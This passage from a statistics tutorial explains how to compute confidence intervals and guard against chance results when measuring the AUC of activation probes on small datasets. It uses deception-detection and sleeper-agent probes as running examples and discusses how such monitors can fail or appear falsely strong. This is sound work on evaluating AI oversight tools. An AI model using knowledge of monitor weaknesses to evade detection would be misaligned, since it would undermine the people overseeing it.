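If a few pairs are in the wrong order, the matched-pair method becomes awkward, because different random matchings contain different numbers of errors. The usual solution is to calculate the interval on the logit scale, where logit(A) = ln(A/(1 − A)). This stretches the range between 0 and 1 over the whole number line, so an AUC of 0.9 becomes 2.20 and an AUC of 0.99 becomes 4.60. *Distributed non-disclosive validation of predictive models by a modified ROC-GLM* gives the procedure, using DeLong's variance:

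1. Convert the measured AUC to its logit.
2. Divide the standard error by A(1 − A), which adjusts it for the stretching.
3. Add and subtract 1.96 of these adjusted standard errors.
4. Convert both limits back with A = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the limit on the logit scale.

*Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling* has an example from drug discovery with an AUC of 0.9, ten active compounds and many inactive ones. The standard error is 0.065, so an interval of two standard errors either way runs from 0.77 to 1.03, which is above the maximum AUC of 1. On the logit scale, the estimate is 2.20 and the standard error is 0.065/(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.72. The limits are then 0.76 and 3.64, which convert back to AUCs of 0.68 and 0.97.

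For the agent probe's AUC of 0.979, the Hanley–McNeil standard error gives a plain interval from 0.946 to 1.012 and a logit interval from 0.905 to 0.996. The matched-pair bound supports the logit interval's lower limit, because even a perfect result on the probe's 37 positives would guarantee an AUC of only 0.92. A lower limit of 0.946 after an imperfect result therefore depends on assumptions about how the scores are distributed.

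Bootstrap intervals also make no allowance for a rare kind of deceptive answer that the sample happens to lack, because the bootstrap can only reuse answers already in the sample. Kumar's interval for the AUC of 0.998 started at 0.996. If half of the 400 test examples were deceptive, even a perfect result would have guaranteed only an AUC of at least 0.985.

Logit intervals also become unstable when the AUC is very close to 1. If one of the 400 pairs is in the wrong order, the AUC is 0.9975. The logit interval then starts at 0.96 with DeLong's standard error of 0.0035, but at 0.41 with Hanley and McNeil's standard error of 0.0081. The 0.41 is absurdly low, and the 0.96 is too high, since even a perfect result would guarantee only 0.86. With so few errors, it's more sensible to treat the matched-pair bound for a perfect result as a ceiling on what the sample can guarantee.

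### How often the intervals contain the true AUC

Statisticians test these methods by simulating many samples from a source with a known AUC and measuring the coverage, which is the share of intervals that contain that AUC.

Kottas and colleagues compared ten confidence intervals on samples of 40, 100 and 200 examples, with true AUCs of about 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. When the two classes were of equal size, the logit interval covered the true AUC 95–96% of the time. Without the logit transformation, the same interval covered it only 89% of the time with 40 examples and an AUC of 0.9. The statistics program SAS used this untransformed interval for ROC curves.

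Shu and Zou (2022), in *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies*, combined the logit scale with DeLong's variance. Coverage was between 94.5% and 95.7% in all their settings, which had true AUCs from 0.7 to 0.9 and total samples as small as 63. When the positives' scores had half the spread of the negatives', Kottas and colleagues found a median coverage of 89%, but Shu and Zou found no such drop. Shu and Zou's result seems more plausible because DeLong's method estimates the variance of each class separately.

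Neither study tested AUCs above 0.9. *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (Cho, Matthews and Harel, 2018) did, but only for intervals without the logit transformation. The paper is mainly about missing diagnoses, but it also simulates complete data for comparison, with 10,000 samples for each combination of settings. The table averages its results over sample sizes of 50, 100 and 200. Newcombe's method is a variant of Hanley and McNeil's that uses the average class size in part of the formula.

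| True AUC | DeLong | Hanley–McNeil | Newcombe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 93.7% | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| 0.90 | 91.4% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| 0.95 | 88.8% | 91.9% | 94.0% |
| 0.99 | 78.7% | 88.0% | 89.2% |

When the true AUC was 0.99, more than a fifth of DeLong's intervals missed it, and nearly all of those lay entirely above it. A sample that happens to give a high AUC also gives a small standard error, so the interval's lower limit can easily end up above the true value. Cho and colleagues conclude that intervals of this type are worth using up to an AUC of 0.95. For estimates close to 1, they mention an exact method that Obuchowski and Lieber introduced in 2002.

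It is less clear how well the logit interval would perform at 0.99. *Overcoming challenges in prevalence meta-analysis* tested it on simple proportions and found very poor coverage near 1, which a correction of 0.5 to the counts fixed. An AUC is not a simple proportion, so this result is only a reason for caution. When the measured AUC is exactly 1, the logit is infinite and the method gives no interval. Kottas and colleagues got a measured AUC of 1 in 14 of the 10,000 samples they simulated with 40 examples and an AUC of 0.9.

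Their own alternative does give an interval when the AUC is 1. It replaces the estimated variance with a maximum that depends only on the AUC and the total sample size n, and widens the interval by 1/(2n) at each end. Its coverage was good in small balanced samples. But after a perfect result the variance term is zero, so the lower limit is 1 − 1/(2n), or 0.9875 for 40 examples. That is far too high, because a sample of that size can support a lower limit of only 0.86. The method also does badly with unbalanced classes. With nine negatives per positive, its median coverage fell to 78%, while the logit interval's was only slightly too low.

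Banks have a similar shortage of positives when they test credit scores, because few borrowers default. In simulations with 15 or fewer defaulters, *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009) found that confidence intervals based on the normal distribution covered the true AUC less than 95% of the time, and that two alternatives did worse. With ten or fewer defaulters, the intervals could also include 0.5 much of the time, wrongly suggesting the score was useless.

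### The same problem in language-model benchmarks

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) studies error bars on small benchmarks for language models. The central limit theorem (CLT) implies that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve, which is the usual justification for error bars of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

One study simulated benchmarks with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. For each size, it drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and generated 200 sets of right and wrong answers for each accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less than 95% of the time. On real results from a 20-question test of tool use, some CLT intervals extended below 0 or above 1, and others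 had zero width.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Wilson or a Bayesian interval for the accuracy of a single model. The Wilson interval moves the estimate away from 0 and 1 before adding the margins, so its width never shrinks to zero. The Bayesian interval starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely and updates on the answers. They consider Clopper–Pearson safe but wider than necessary. They favour Bayesian methods for the harder cases they tested: comparisons between two models, groups of related questions, and the F1 score, which combines a classifier's precision with its detection rate. They deliberately name no sample size above which the CLT becomes safe.

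They didn't test the AUC, so their results apply to it only by analogy. The zero-width intervals and the simulations by Cho and colleagues show that the AUC has the same problem, but the Wilson interval can't be applied to it as easily. Kottas and colleagues tried the interval on AUCs, using the total sample size as the number of trials. Its coverage was close to 95% at an AUC of 0.9 but fell to 92% at lower AUCs. After a perfect result on 20 examples per class, this version would give a lower limit of 0.91, which is again too high. The Bayesian method is safer if the trials are the 20 matched pairs. Its one-sided lower bound is then 0.87, almost the same as the exact bound of 0.86.

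Their advice does apply directly to a probe's detection rate at a threshold fixed in advance, because that rate is a simple proportion. For the agent probe's 7 detections out of 37, the CLT interval is 6% to 32% and the Wilson interval is 9% to 34%.

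## How a small pool can be separated by chance

The lower bound of 0.86 after a perfect result on 20 examples per class applies only to a fixed classifier. A team that trains a probe on its small pool, or tries many probes and keeps the best, can get a high AUC even from activations that have nothing to do with the labels. This is called accidental separability, which means that the classes split cleanly in a small pool but would not in new data.

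### A perfect fit to the training examples

A linear probe draws a flat boundary through activation space to separate positives from negatives. Even if someone labels the examples by coin toss, a boundary may still separate the two classes, depending on how many examples there are and how many weights the probe has.

The information theorist Thomas Cover published a formula for this in 1965, and Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation. With n examples and m weights:

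Separable labellings = 2 × [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, m − 1)]

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. There are 2ⁿ possible labellings. A boundary without an intercept has one weight per activation value and must pass through the origin. An intercept removes that restriction and adds one weight, so a probe with an intercept on d activation values has m = d + 1 weights.

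The derivation adds the examples one at a time. A separable labelling of the old examples stays separable when the new example gets at least one of the two labels. It stays separable with either label if some separating boundary can pass through the new example, because a small shift then puts the example on either side. Forcing the boundary through a point leaves m − 1 free weights, so the number of labellings that allow both labels equals the number of separable labellings of the old examples with m − 1 weights. Repeating this step gives the formula.

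For example, four points in a plane have two values each, so m = 3 and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the labellings that put one pair of opposite corners in each class.

For a pool of 40 examples, the share of separable labellings rises steeply with the number of weights.

| Weights, including the intercept | Share of labellings that are separable |
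|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05% |
| 15 | 5% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 25 | 95% |
| 30 | 99.95% |
| 40 or more | 100% |

When there are at least as many weights as examples, the sum includes every term and comes to 2ⁿ, the number of possible labellings. A probe with an intercept can therefore separate up to d + 1 examples however they are labelled. Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 activation values per layer, so a probe on one layer can separate 100 examples under any labelling. *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964), an earlier report with the same theorem, showed that a linear classifier can separate an average of two randomly labelled examples per weight before it fails. For this probe, that is more than 16,000 examples.

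A training AUC of 1.0 is then uninformative, because random labels would have given the same result. Cover called a new example ambiguous if some of the boundaries that separate the training examples put it on the positive side and others put it on the negative side. When there are no more training examples than activation values, every new example is ambiguous. Probes can still work in practice because examples of the same class tend to bunch together and training methods tend to place the boundary in the middle of the gap between classes. Cover deliberately left out both factors.

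Cover's formula requires the examples to be in general position, meaning that any m or fewer of them are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). In the plane, with an intercept, this rules out three points on one line. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) point out in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* that the condition usually fails when data concentrate on a low-dimensional structure, and they give bounds for that case. Let r be the number of dimensions the examples span, and s the largest number such that any s of the examples are linearly independent. If s is positive and smaller than r, the number of separable labellings lies between the formula's value for s weights and its value for r weights.

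If 100 examples spanned only 30 dimensions, including the one for the intercept, fewer than 1 in 40,000 labellings would be separable. This holds only if the activations lie exactly in the smaller space, because even a little variation in other directions raises r. If the 100 examples are linearly independent, every labelling is separable, though the probe may need very large weights to separate the classes.

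In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how often real activations are separable under their real labels. They fitted a linear classifier (a support vector machine) with very little penalty on large weights to activations from each of 28 layers on six text-classification datasets, including one on sarcasm and one on hate speech. It made no training errors in 152 of the 168 cases, or 90.5%. The share was lowest for CounterFact, a dataset of factual claims, at 22 of 28 layers, and highest for sarcasm, at all 28. Some of the fits did not converge, so Gao and colleagues treat the result as a diagnostic signal rather than proof.

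Perfect separation in training did not lead to perfect test accuracy. A dataset called Common was separable at 24 of 28 layers, but the best layer's test accuracy with the paper's own probe was 72–75%, depending on the model. That probe penalizes large weights. Without a penalty, logistic regression has no finite solution on separable data, because scaling up the weights always improves the fit. The penalty gives the probe a definite direction, but the training AUC is still not a useful measure of performance.

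### Chance results on held-out examples

Testing on held-out examples removes this problem on average. A probe trained on random labels has an expected AUC of 0.5 on new examples, but its AUC on a small test set can be far from 0.5.

The covariance formula for the variance of the AUC shows how far. If a fixed score is unrelated to the labels, A is 0.5. Of any three unrelated scores, each is equally likely to be the highest or the lowest, so Q₁ and Q₂ are both 1/3. Putting these values into the formula gives the standard deviation of a useless score's AUC:

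Standard deviation = √[(n₁ + n₀ + 1) ÷ (12 × n₁ × n₀)]

This result is exact for any distribution of scores, as long as there are no ties. The probability of a perfect AUC is 1/C(n₁ + n₀, n₁), because all arrangements of positives and negatives in the ranking are equally likely and only one puts every positive above every negative.

| Examples per class | Standard deviation | AUC reached by about one useless score in 20 | Chance of an AUC of 1.0 |
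|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1 in 20 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.84 | 1 in 252 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 1 in 184,756 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 1 in 138 billion |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 1 in 10⁵⁹ |

An 80/20 split of 40 transcripts leaves four deceptive and four honest ones for the test, and one useless score in 70 would separate them perfectly by chance. With ten per class, a perfect result is almost never due to luck if the researcher tried only one score. A moderately good result could easily be due to luck, since about one useless score in 20 has an AUC of 0.73 or more.

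The formula is for a fixed classifier. Chance results in cross-validation can vary more than it implies.

### Keeping the best of many probes

Researchers rarely know in advance which layer of a model carries the information they want, so they often train a probe on every layer and report the best result. Suppose 30 layers give independent, useless scores on 20 examples per class. Each layer's AUC is then roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.092. The highest of 30 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, so the best AUC averages 0.5 + 2.04 × 0.092, or about 0.69.

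| Useless scores tried | 10 per class | 20 per class | 100 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 30 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.63 |

Each layer of a language model adds to the output of the one before, so layers are not independent in practice, and neighbouring layers tend to rank the examples similarly. The best of 30 real layers will therefore exceed 0.5 by less than the table shows. If all the layers ranked the examples identically, picking the best one would not inflate the AUC. A smooth peak across several neighbouring layers is weak evidence of a real signal, because a chance separation in one layer tends to appear in its neighbours too.

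Testing twenty layers, three token positions and five penalty strengths takes 300 probes, and a researcher may also try other prompts or ways of averaging. Each attempt is another chance to separate the pool by luck, including attempts that never appear in the paper.

The table also helps identify results that chance cannot explain. In Anthropic's test on sleeper agents, the best of 1,000 random directions had an AUC of 0.953. Even with 20 examples per class, the best of 1,000 useless scores would average about 0.79, so the two kinds of prompt must have differed greatly in the model's activations.

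### Reversing scores that come out below 0.5

Some researchers report whichever is larger, the AUC or 1 − AUC. They reason that a score that consistently ranks positives below negatives is as informative as one that ranks them above, since its sign can be reversed. But a useless score has an AUC below 0.5 half the time, and this practice turns each of those results into a value above 0.5. The average reported AUC for a useless score is then about 0.8 standard deviations above 0.5, which is 0.61 with ten examples per class and 0.57 with 20.

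Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) used this correction in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection*. They gave 200 competition mathematics problems to a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. It finished reasoning on about 124 of them and reached the 10,000-token limit before finishing on the other 76. To predict the outcome from activations early in the reasoning, the researchers trained a logistic regression on the 3,584 activation values at token 150, separately for each of the 28 layers, with five-fold cross-validation. The best layer was layer 20, with an AUC of 0.608 ± 0.080.

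With 124 examples in one class and 76 in the other, the AUC of a useless score has a standard deviation of 0.042. If Oladri and colleagues applied the correction once per layer, to the average over the folds, useless layers would have an average AUC of about 0.53. If they applied it within each fold, where the classes have only about 25 and 15 examples, the average would be about 0.58. They do not specify which they did, but the AUCs of 0.536 at the first layer and 0.541 at the last suggest they applied it once per layer.

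Choosing the best layer raises the chance level further. With one correction per layer, the best of 28 independent useless layers would average an AUC of about 0.60. Real layers are correlated, so the 0.608 should be compared with a chance level between 0.53 and 0.60. The result is therefore weak evidence that the activations predict whether the model will finish.

The paper's main comparison is better protected against chance. At nine points between tokens 50 and 300, Oladri and colleagues compared the activation probe with a baseline that used only visible signs, such as repeated phrases and the model's uncertainty about the next token. They used layer 16, which they had chosen before looking at the other layers, and treated both methods' AUCs the same way. The probe had the higher AUC at eight of the nine points, and its average lead across all nine was 0.035. Because the nine points come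 from the same 200 runs, the significance test kept them together, giving a p-value of 0.063. Oladri and colleagues reasonably describe the result as a modest signal and say their sample is too small to confirm it.

A logistic regression doesn't need the correction, because the training labels determine which direction is positive. If its held-out AUC is below 0.5, it has failed to generalize. The correction can also hide serious failures. Reversing the scores of Kumar's deception probe would have raised its AUC from 0.215 to 0.785, but someone using the probe as a monitor would not know to reverse them.

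### Selection before cross-validation

Cross-validation does not protect against choices made beforehand using the whole pool. Suppose a team has 20 deceptive and 20 honest transcripts and thinks 8,192 activation values are too many. It picks the 20 values that differ most between the two classes across all 40 transcripts, then cross-validates a probe on those values. Although the probe never trains on the fold it is tested on, the transcripts in that fold helped to choose the values it uses.

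The effect can be large. Suppose the labels are random and the 8,192 values are independent and normally distributed. The best single value would have an AUC of about 0.85 by chance. A score that added up the best 20, each with the sign that fits the training labels, would have a cross-validated AUC above 0.99 but an AUC of 0.5 on new transcripts. Real activation values are correlated, which reduces the effect, but the size of the error would still be unknown.

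Research on autism suggests that errors of this type affect published results. In *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019) reviewed studies that used machine learning to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people. Studies with smaller samples reported higher accuracy, although more training data should normally help. Small studies also vary more, so the same pattern could arise if researchers mostly published their good results. They used simulations to test whether validation methods that control overfitting poorly could be responsible, and found that K-fold cross-validation gave strongly biased performance estimates.

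K-fold cross-validation has no such upward bias if the team fixes everything except the weights in advance. The bias arises when the held-out examples influence the choice of layer, activation values or penalty strength.

### Nested cross-validation

One solution is to make the choices in advance, as Oladri and colleagues did with layer 16. A team with plenty of data can instead make them on a separate validation set. Gao and colleagues chose the penalty strength and the best layer by validation accuracy, then reported that layer's accuracy on test examples they had not used for either choice.

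A small pool cannot spare a validation set, but nested cross-validation can make the choices inside the training part of each fold. For 20 deceptive and 20 honest transcripts, it works as follows:

1. Split the pool into five outer folds and set one aside, leaving 32 transcripts.
2. Split those 32 into inner folds, and use ordinary cross-validation on them to compare every combination of layer, penalty and other settings.
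3. Train a probe on all 32 transcripts with the best combination.
4. Score the eight transcripts in the outer fold with that probe.
5. Repeat for the other four outer folds, making all the choices again from scratch.

The outer folds may end up with different layers, which is fine because choosing a layer is part of the procedure being evaluated. With 32 transcripts, the inner comparison will often pick a layer that scored well by chance. The probe will then do worse on the outer fold, which will lower the final AUC.

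Nested cross-validation does not account for decisions that a researcher makes after seeing the final result. If a team dislikes the AUC, rewrites the prompts and repeats the procedure, it is again picking the best of several attempts.

### Permutation tests

Nested cross-validation removes the bias from selection, but the resulting AUC can still be high by luck. A permutation test measures how often that would happen without any signal:

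1. Run the complete procedure on the real labels and record the AUC.
2. Shuffle the labels among the examples, which keeps the class sizes the same but breaks any connection between labels and activations.
3. Run the complete procedure again on the shuffled labels, including every choice of layer and settings, and record the AUC.
4. Repeat the shuffling and rerunning many times.
5. Calculate the p-value as (1 + the number of shuffled runs that did at least as well as the real one) ÷ (1 + the number of shuffled runs).

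The added 1s count the real run as one of the arrangements, so the p-value cannot be zero. With 200 shuffles, the smallest p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005.

Every choice made using the real labels must be repeated for each set of shuffled labels. If a researcher picks the best of 30 layers on the real labels but tests only that layer on the shuffled ones, the real result has had 30 chances to be high by luck, while each shuffled result has had only one. Each shuffled run should therefore pick its own best layer. Similarly, if a team reports the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC, the shuffled runs must do the same, which raises the chance level by the right amount.

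The computation is usually manageable. Nested cross-validation with 20 layers, ten penalty strengths, and five inner and five outer folds requires about 5,000 fits, and 200 shuffles bring the total to about a million. Each fit is a logistic regression on a few dozen examples, and the language model needs to run only once per example.

In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) combined nested cross-validation with a permutation test on a small pool. The study compared how six language models respond to prompts that conflict mildly with their values, such as a request to draft a message with an unkind premise. Llama-3.3-70B asked a clarifying question or otherwise sidestepped the request on 42 of 100 prompts and gave a substantive response to the other 58. Jalal-Kamali tested whether a probe could predict which it would do from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt.

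Jalal-Kamali points out that with 8,192 inputs and 100 examples, the probe was certain to fit its training data perfectly. The study therefore used five-fold cross-validation, with the same proportions of the two classes in each fold, and nested cross-validation to choose the penalty strength for the logistic regression. Jalal-Kamali did this at every fourth layer of the model, then reran the procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels.

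The results are in balanced accuracy rather than AUC. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positives and the share of negatives that the probe classified correctly, and chance is 0.5, as it is for AUC. Balanced accuracy was 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20, and it stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. The probe did better than its shuffled runs at every layer from 4 onward, and from layer 16 onward it did better than all 200 of them, which gives a p-value of about 0.005.

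Layer 0 shows why the whole procedure has to be rerun. Its balanced accuracy was 0.63 on 42 positives and 58 negatives, which a fixed classifier with no signal would reach only about once in 200 tries. Layer 0 would look significant by that standard, but it is the only layer that Jalal-Kamali does not list as beating its shuffled runs. Chance results from the full procedure probably varied more than those of a fixed classifier would.

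Jalal-Kamali tested each layer separately, so the p-values do not account for the choice of the best layer. A strict correction would multiply 0.005 by the 20 layers to give 0.1, which is too pessimistic here. From layer 16 onward, no shuffled run matched the real probe at its own layer, so none of those 3,200 runs can have reached the peak of 0.866. The peak may be inflated because it is the best of 20 results, but not by much, since all the layers from 36 to 76 scored at least 0.83.

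### What a significant result leaves open

A significant permutation test shows that the activations and labels in the pool are related, but not how. The relationship could be a class difference built into the data. Jalal-Kamali checked for this by training the same kind of probe on the activations of a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had not written any of the responses. That probe reached 0.72, so the main probe was probably detecting, in part, the ambiguity of the prompts.

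An AUC can be significantly above chance and still be imprecise. Suppose a fixed classifier has an AUC of 0.75 on 20 examples per class. That is 2.7 standard deviations above 0.5, and a useless score would do as well only about three times in 1,000. But the 95% interval, computed on the logit scale, runs from 0.57 to 0.87. The classifier is therefore very unlikely to be useless, but it could be anywhere from barely better than useless to quite good.

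Another of Jalal-Kamali's experiments shows how much an AUC can vary even when the signal is clearly real. Jalal-Kamali split the 100 prompts into two halves, computed the difference between the two classes' average activations in one half, and used it to score the other half, then repeated this with the halves swapped. The AUC was 0.89 one way and 0.96 the other. With about 20 positives and 30 negatives in each half, an AUC of 0.89 has a standard error of about 0.05, so a gap of 0.07 is unsurprising.

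## Related examples and differences built into the data

The standard errors and p-values so far assume that the examples are independent, but examples in safety datasets often aren't. A team that wants 200 deceptive transcripts may write ten scenario templates and have a language model fill in each one 20 times. A cluster is a group of examples that resemble one another because they share a template, scenario, episode or source. If a probe catches the deception in one version of a scenario, it will probably catch it in the other 19 too, so those 19 add much less evidence than 19 new scenarios would.

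### The design effect

The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how similar results are within a cluster. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters. At ρ = 0, the results for two examples from the same template are no more alike than those for any other two, and at ρ = 1 they are always the same.

Suppose n results, each with variance σ², come in clusters of m. If they were independent, their average would have a variance of σ²/n. But each result shares its cluster with m − 1 others, and its covariance with each of them is ρσ². Adding these covariances gives:

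Variance of the average = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Survey statisticians call the part in brackets the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent examples that would give an equally precise estimate. For 200 positives from ten templates, m is 20. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 200 positives give about the same precision as 200/10.5 ≈ 19 independent ones.

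| Templates behind 200 positives | Positives per template | Effective number, ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 100 | 2 | 182 | 133 | 105 |
| 40 | 5 | 143 | 67 | 43 |
| 20 | 10 | 105 | 36 | 22 |
| 10 | 20 | 69 | 19 | 11 |

Adding more versions of the same templates hardly helps. As m grows, the effective number of independent positives approaches the number of clusters divided by ρ, which is 10/0.5 = 20 here.

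The formula is exact for averages when all clusters are the same size. It is only a guide for the AUC, which compares two classes that may be clustered differently. Multiplying each class's term in the variance by that class's design effect gives a reasonable approximation. If 200 negatives also came from ten separate templates with ρ = 0.5, an AUC of 0.9 would have a standard error of about 0.05 instead of 0.016.

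A simulation by Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, provides a check on this approximation. They modelled a blood test for pigs, with 100 animals and six measurements each. In one version, 40 animals were always negative and 60 always positive. When ρ was 0.98, intervals that allowed for the clusters were 2.4 times as wide as intervals that ignored them, which matches the square root of the design effect. When ρ was 0.45, they were about 1.7 times as wide, against a predicted 1.8. The approximation was accurate in this case, and slightly cautious at the lower correlation.

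### Standard errors for clustered examples

Obuchowski extended DeLong's method to clustered data in 1997. It works like this:

1. Compute each example's share of correctly ordered pairs, as in DeLong's method, and subtract the AUC.
2. In each cluster, add up these differences for the positives to get a total P, and for the negatives to get a total N.
3. Variance of the AUC = (sum of P²)/n₁² + (sum of N²)/n₀² + 2 × (sum of P × N)/(n₁ × n₀).

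Each sum also needs multiplying by k/(k − 1), where k is the number of clusters it covers.

In the earlier example with an AUC of 0.80, the four deceptive transcripts had shares of 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.4, which differ from the AUC by 0.2, 0.2, 0 and −0.4. Suppose the first two came from one scenario and the last two from another. The differences then total 0.4 for the first scenario and −0.4 for the second, and the squares of these totals add up to 0.32. Multiplying by 2/(2 − 1) and dividing by 4² gives 0.04, twice the 0.02 that DeLong's method gave. If the honest transcripts are independent, the standard error of the AUC rises from 0.17 to 0.22. Two scenarios are far too few for a trustworthy estimate, but the arithmetic is the same with 50.

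Software for this method is available. Cleveland Clinic's *ROC analysis of clustered data with R* applies the method to scans of 65 arteries from 36 patients and gets an AUC of 0.984 with a standard error of 0.011. The 95% interval ends at 1.005, above the maximum possible AUC of 1, so intervals for clustered data should also be computed on the logit scale when the AUC is near 1.

The last term in the variance matters when a cluster contains both classes. If a scenario raises the scores of all its transcripts, its deceptive transcripts outscore a larger share of the honest ones than usual, but fewer deceptive transcripts than usual outscore its honest ones. P is then positive and N is negative, so their product is negative and reduces the variance.

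This explains a large difference between the results of two sets of simulations. Bay, Glynn and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Risk Prediction with Hierarchical Data*, simulated strongly correlated measurements within people and families, and gave each measurement its class at random. DeLong's intervals, which ignore clusters, still contained the true AUC about 94% of the time. When Pang and colleagues simulated data in which each animal belonged to only one class, ordinary bootstrap intervals contained the true AUC only 55–57% of the time under the strongest clustering. Clusters therefore make such intervals least reliable when each cluster belongs to a single class, as with a template that generates only attacks. A team can reduce the problem by writing an honest and a deceptive version of every scenario.

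The cluster bootstrap is simpler than Obuchowski's formula and handles both situations. It draws whole clusters with replacement, keeps every example in each, computes the AUC, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. In Pang and colleagues' simulations, where each cluster was an animal, these intervals contained the true AUC about 94% of the time at every strength of clustering. A variant that also resampled the measurements within each animal gave wider intervals than necessary when the clustering was weak.

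The choice of cluster determines what kind of new data the confidence interval applies to. *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) resamples patients rather than images, because the classifier has to work on new patients. In AI safety, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tests probes on 700 episodes from 14 scenarios, where an episode is one complete run of an AI agent. The probes score single steps, but steps from the same episode share much of their context, so the paper resamples whole episodes to compute its 95% intervals. The intervals also include the variation from drawing different training examples.

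These intervals describe the uncertainty about further episodes in the same 14 scenarios, which average 50 episodes each. An interval for new scenarios would have to resample the scenarios, and 14 is a small number for that.

These methods are for a fixed classifier, so they leave out the extra variation in a cross-validated AUC.

### Planning the number of sources

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) used real language-model results to measure how much clustering weakens a test. One of the benchmarks, GSM-Symbolic, contains many versions of each of its school mathematics templates. Qiu had a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, attempt each problem 64 times, then used the answers to simulate repeated tests of 100 problems. The tests differed only in how many templates the problems came from.

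| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals | Coverage of cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary intervals stayed about 13.5 points wide even as the scores became more than three times as variable. Qiu's scores are average success rates rather than AUCs, so the design effect applies to them more directly.

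Qiu checked whether a team could predict this increase before running a test. Pilot data from 15 questions gave a ρ of 0.74. On other questions, the standard deviation with ten templates was 3.52 times that with 100. The simple design effect predicted a ratio of only 2.77. This was too low because the 100-template test used a large share of the available templates, so repeated tests overlapped and varied less. Correcting for these small pools raised the prediction to 3.49. These figures are medians over 20 ways of dividing the questions, and the errors in individual predictions ranged from −13% to +16%.

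The second benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. Tasks from the same repository were much less alike, with a typical ρ of about 0.03. Choosing 40 tasks from two repositories gave a standard deviation of 9.0 points, compared with 7.1 for 40 random tasks. Public results from ten earlier systems predicted the ratio for a typical new system to within 3%.

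The gap between 0.03 and 0.74 is too wide to assume a value of ρ for a new dataset. A safety team could estimate ρ from an earlier probe's scores on similar data, but only cautiously, because Qiu found that ρ depends on the model as well as the benchmark.

An outside estimate of ρ is particularly useful when there are few clusters, because the cluster bootstrap can't measure differences between sources missing from the sample. Its coverage fell to 53% when all the tasks came from two repositories and to zero when they came from one. Qiu instead multiplied the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect, using ρ from the pilot data. This restored coverage to 93–98% on the mathematics problems and 94–95% on the programming tasks. For ten templates with ten problems each, the multiplier is √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or about 2.8.

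### Near-duplicates on both sides of a split

Clusters can also inflate a cross-validated AUC. Suppose a pool of 20 deceptive and 20 honest transcripts consists of 20 different transcripts and an exact copy of each, and the labels are random except that each copy has the same label as its original. With five ordinary folds, about 84% of the held-out transcripts have their copy in the training set. A probe that fits its training examples perfectly will classify all of these correctly. The cross-validated AUC will be above 0.9 even though the true AUC is 0.5.

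A probe can learn to recognise a template even though its versions are rarely exact copies. If all versions have the same label, the probe can predict that label just by recognising the template.

Grouped folds prevent this leak by keeping each cluster in one fold:

1. Record the source of every example.
2. Deal whole clusters into the folds, keeping the classes as balanced as possible.
3. Use the same grouping for the inner folds of nested cross-validation, so that the choice of layer doesn't reward recognising templates either.

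If the same question appears once with an honest answer and once with a deceptive one, both examples belong in the same fold. Splitting them can push the AUC below 0.5, because a probe that has learned from the honest example to associate the question with honesty will tend to give the deceptive answer a low score.

Shared sources are easy to miss. GSM-Symbolic has templates at three difficulty levels, all derived from the same 100 original questions. Qiu first split the templates separately within each level, so no template was in both the pilot and the held-out data, but 28–37 of the original questions were. When Qiu split by original question instead, the main result hardly changed, but a correction for scores based on 16 attempts worked less well than it had seemed to. Similarly, all scenarios in a safety dataset that a language model derived from one seed example should count as one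 cluster.

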